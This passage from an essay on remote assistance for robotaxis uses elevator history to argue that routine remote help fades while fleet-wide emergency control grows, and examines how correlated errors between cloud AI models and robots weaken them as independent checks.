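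Elevators still have a link to a person. The European Union's Lifts Directive requires every new passenger elevator to have a two-way connection to a rescue service, and the connection must work without the normal power supply. The person who answers finds out who is inside, keeps them calm and sends a technician, but doesn't drive the elevator or judge whether the doors should close.

Control over elevators as a group grew as the attendants left. In American buildings, a smoke detector or a firefighter's key can bring all the elevators to a main floor and open their doors. Firefighters can then take one over from inside. Attendants could once have been told to take their cars to that floor, but without them the building needs a command that reaches every car.

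| Job | In elevators | What this suggests for robotaxis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine operation | Software and switches took over | Remote answers to ordinary questions fade |
| Talking to passengers | A telephone replaced the attendant | Voice contact stays, though AI may answer first |
| Rescue | Technicians and firefighters still come | Field crews stay |
| Emergency control of the group | Automatic recall and a firefighter's key | Fleet-wide commands become more important |

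The elevator comparison supports the view that remote operators are temporary for routine help and permanent for emergencies. But an elevator is more like an unattended metro, where control-room staff have lasted for decades, than a robotaxi. It runs in a closed shaft, so it never has to interpret what a school bus is doing, and it doesn't block an ambulance on the street when it gets stuck. Elevators could lose their attendants because engineers had removed almost every situation that called for judgment, which they can't do on public roads.

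The elevator telephone also lasted because laws require it. A building owner saves money by neglecting the line, and may not notice it is dead until someone is trapped. If robotaxi companies kept only an emergency line, regulators would need to test it, including how it handles many calls at once. Demand for rescue can surge even with a technology as mature as the elevator. New York firefighters carried out about 800 elevator rescues during the blackout of August 2003.

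### From helping one robot to governing the fleet

The two jobs have different requirements, and a company that plans only for the first may be unprepared for the second.

| | Help for one robot | Authority over the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical decision | May this car pass the stopped van? | Should all cars leave the district? |
| How often | Many times a day | A few times a year |
| Information needed | The scene around one robot | Patterns across robots, weather, power cuts and police requests |
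| Cost of a mistake | Usually one delay or one crash | Hundreds of stranded cars, or a fault that keeps spreading |
| Who can decide | A trained agent | Someone who may halt the company's income |

The remote operator's job of stopping cars in an emergency can become more important even as the job of helping individual cars shrinks, because a shared fault does more harm in a larger fleet. Suppose a bad update gives each moving car a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash every hour. With about 1,600 Waymo cars moving, as in February 2026, there would be about one crash every six hours. With a fleet of 20,000 cars and the same share moving, there would be about one every hour.

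Staff need commands besides an immediate stop, because stopping every car where it stands would turn a software fault into something like the stall in Wuhan. They need to be able to tell cars to accept no new rides, keep out of an area, park at the next safe place, or return to the depot. For a humanoid, the safest command may be to put down what it is holding and sit. The company also has to be able to reverse an update and check that the reversal worked before sending the robots out again.

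These commands must work when the ordinary system doesn't. If they travel through the same servers as the faulty update, one failure could disable both. A separate route would help, as would a rule that robots park themselves when they lose contact for too long. But a separate route also gives attackers another way in, and someone who took over the stop command could block a city. Requiring two people to approve the most drastic commands would reduce that danger but add a delay of perhaps a minute.

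The person in charge also needs to be allowed to be wrong. A manager who withdraws hundreds of cars soon after a power cut begins loses an afternoon's fares, and if no jam follows, the withdrawal has no visible benefit. A company could set the conditions for withdrawal in advance and promise not to penalize staff who apply them. Otherwise, managers may have authority over the fleet on paper but not use it, much like an operator who never refuses a proposal.

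The loss of routine work could weaken fleet-level control in two ways. First, the company would lose an early sign of trouble. Waymo's alert for dark traffic signals, for example, depends on cars sending requests for help. If the software's confidence rises and the cars send fewer requests, the company needs other signs, such as how many cars are standing still or braking hard in the same area. Second, staff would lose the work that teaches them what the robots do badly. Someone who has answered thousands of requests is better prepared to recognize a strange pattern than someone who joined after the requests stopped. Companies that phase out routine help will have to provide that experience through replays, field work and rehearsals.

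### AI models as first responders

A robot could send its requests to a large AI model in the cloud, which would answer the easy ones and pass the rest to a human operator. A model can answer hundreds of cars at once, doesn't get tired, and can be much larger than the software that fits in a car. FleetAgent, the research system that describes road scenes for operators, is a step in this direction.

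A model could handle surges better than any affordable number of staff. With enough computing power, it could answer all 829 blackout cars in the queue example within seconds, but it could also send every car the same wrong answer just as quickly. A model in the cloud also can't help when the connection fails, as it may have in Wuhan.

Much depends on whether the model fails on the same cases as the robot. Suppose robots send 10,000 proposals, 500 of them wrong, and the model judges 98% of the 10,000 correctly. Its 200 mistakes could be spread evenly across the proposals, or they could fall mostly on the 500 that the robots got wrong.

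| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's overall accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong proposals it catches | 490 | 350 |
| Wrong proposals it approves | 10 | 150 |
| Good proposals it refuses | 190 | 50 |

The second model is as accurate as the first but lets through 15 times as many wrong proposals. It would even look better in daily use, because it holds up fewer robots unnecessarily. These numbers are illustrative, but there are good reasons to expect some overlap between the model's mistakes and the robot's. The model sees the scene through the robot's own cameras, and if the company trained both on the same recordings, both will have seen few examples of the same rare things.

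Research on language models has found a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure doesn't carry over to robots, because the models were answering written questions rather than interpreting street scenes, but the results make it risky to assume that a model from another supplier is an independent check.

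Operators share some of these weaknesses, since they also depend on the robot's cameras. But they bring knowledge from outside the robot's training data, and may recognize a funeral procession or a film set that neither system has learned. A company can measure how much this helps by giving planted errors to the robot's software, the model and the operators, and comparing which ones each misses. If the operators catch almost nothing that the model misses, they add little as a second check on individual cases, and the company could move them to fleet-level work.

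Until a company has that evidence, it matters which cases reach a person. If the model passes on only the cases where its confidence is low or its answer differs from the robot's, nobody will review the 150 wrong proposals in the table that both approve. The company could also send operators a random 5% of the cases where robot and model agree. In this example that is 480 cases, including seven or eight shared mistakes. The operators would prevent few accidents this way, but within 10,000 requests they would discover that the robot and the model make the same mistakes.
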